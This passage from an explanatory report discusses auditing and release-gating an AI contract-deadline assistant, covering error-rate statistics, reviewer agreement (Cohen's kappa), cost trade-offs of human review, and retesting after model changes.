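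The firm should therefore treat 60 as a probable minimum. If its rule were to repeat any review that had found less than 70% of the errors, an estimate of 60 would put this review at 83%, and the batch would pass even if there were actually 100 errors and reviewers had found only half of them.

### A release gate and its uncertain reference

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a system that uses such measurements to decide whether each version is ready for release. The system tested a marketing analysis assistant 38 times over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. It measured task success, context retention, response time, safety and the share of answers that included a source when one was needed. A version passed if it met all five thresholds. The system rejected a version if any result fell below 70% of its threshold, and held all others for human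 review.

The gate passed 36 runs and rejected the first two, in which only half of the answers that needed a source had one. It would have passed those two as well without the check for sources. This is good evidence that the gate could detect a badly broken version, but the gate didn't measure how often answers were false. The check for sources tested whether an answer had a citation, but not whether the source supported the answer. The largest set of test questions had 133 entries, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the error rate on such questions was below about 2.3%.

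Maiorano also had two people assess 60 answers, 20 that the gate had failed and 40 that it had passed, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 83.3%, or 50 answers. That sounds high, but both accepted most of the answers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.359, which means chance alone would have produced agreement on about 74% of the answers. The published figures also imply that one person rejected 12 answers and the other rejected 6, and that only 4 answers were rejected by both. The share of bad answers was therefore 20% according to one person and 10% according to the other.

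The people agreed even less with the gate, on 66.7% and 63.3% of the answers. The gate failed 20 answers, all because the response was slow or the question went to the wrong component. A reader of the answer couldn't see either problem, so the disagreement isn't necessarily a fault in the gate. But a model judge rejected 9 of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, some because they described features that didn't exist.

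When people disagree this much, collecting more answers narrows the statistical range but doesn't settle who is right. The correction by Lee and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it treats the human labels as true. Contract dates leave less room for opinion than marketing advice, but lawyers may disagree about whether 120 days' notice runs from the day a letter is sent or the day it arrives. If they disagree on 1% of the audited answers, the firm can't claim an error rate of 0.65% without saying whose reading it used.

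The firm can reduce the problem by having two people label each audited answer independently and a third resolve disagreements by a written rule. The third person should also recheck a random sample of the answers that the first two accepted, because both may have made the same mistake. If a clause remains ambiguous, the firm should count it separately instead of marking it right or wrong.

### Deciding whether to release

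Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the alternatives. Suppose employees take 30 minutes to look up an answer by hand and get 3% of these answers wrong. The options for the contract system are then as follows.

| Option | Staff hours a month | Wrong answers in use |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything unchecked | 0 | 400 |
| Run both automated checks and look up the flagged answers by hand | 330 | 140 |
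| Also review every remaining answer | 1,139 | 82 |
| Look up all 10,000 answers by hand | 5,000 | 300 |

At these rates, both options with checks take less time and produce fewer errors than doing all the work by hand. Adding the full review takes 808 more hours and prevents about 58 errors, so it is worthwhile only if preventing an average error is worth more than 14 hours of work. This again favours limiting the review to the most valuable contracts.

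The harm also depends on the direction of the error. Ghafouri used fixed rules to assign each planted error one of four levels of possible harm. A dose ten times too high received the highest level, and a dose ten times too low received the second highest. No clinician had reviewed the levels. The contract firm's audit should likewise count notice deadlines that are too late separately from those that are too early, which do much less harm.

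Errors matter less when someone can still correct them. If an employee discovers in November that the Norwell deadline came from the outdated clause, the firm only has to change a calendar entry. After 1 December, the firm can no longer stop the renewal. It could therefore let the system answer questions freely but require someone to recheck the contract before the firm sends a notice or lets a deadline pass.

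Withholding an answer can also cause harm. The table applies only if someone looks up every rejected answer. If nobody does, the employee who asked may miss the same deadline they would have missed with a wrong answer. Each withheld answer therefore needs a named person responsible for replying by a set date.

The firm should set its limit on the error rate before it sees the results, then compare that limit with the upper end of the audit's range. If it can tolerate 1%, an audit that finds 19 errors in 3,000 answers just meets the limit. Two errors in 300 give nearly the same rate, but the true rate could be as high as 2.4%, so the firm would have to audit more answers before release.

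### Testing again after a change

An audit covers the system as it was when it produced the answers. A new model, a reworded prompt or a large supplier's new standard contract can change the error rate, and a new model can also change the judge's catch rate. Han cites research finding that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's accuracy, estimated on one model's answers, holds for another's. After an upgrade, the firm therefore needs to test its checks on wrong answers from the new model.

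Maiorano's tests ran automatically after every change to the main version of the software, usually in under ten minutes. Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues' *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization* lists change controls and dated versions of documents among the consulting firm's measures. The contract firm should also record the exact model version, so that it notices when the provider replaces the model.

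Part of the test set should stay fixed. Maiorano kept adding harder questions, and the assistant's success rate fell over the four weeks. The harder questions probably explain the fall, but because the test set changed, it's hard to rule out that the assistant got worse.

Comparing an old version with a new one takes less work than a full audit. The firm can put the same 1,000 questions to both and read only the answers that differ. If 50 differ, any change in the number of errors comes from those 50. The comparison misses wrong answers that both versions share, so it doesn't replace the audit of released answers.

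### Tasks to keep away from a model

Some tasks shouldn't go to a model even if its test results look good. If one error would be catastrophic and nobody could correct it in time, the firm might need to show an error rate below one in a million. By the rule of three, that takes three million audited answers without an error. A task also shouldn't go to a model if nobody can establish the right answer, because the firm then can't count errors, or if checking an answer properly takes as long as working it out.

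Questions that a database can answer should also go to a database, not a model. Many of the firm's 10,000 monthly questions are probably about the same few dates and notice periods. The firm could use the model once to extract these values from each contract, have two people check them separately, and store them in a table. Ordinary software would then answer the repeated questions, and the firm would need the model again only for new contracts, amendments and questions that the table doesn't cover.
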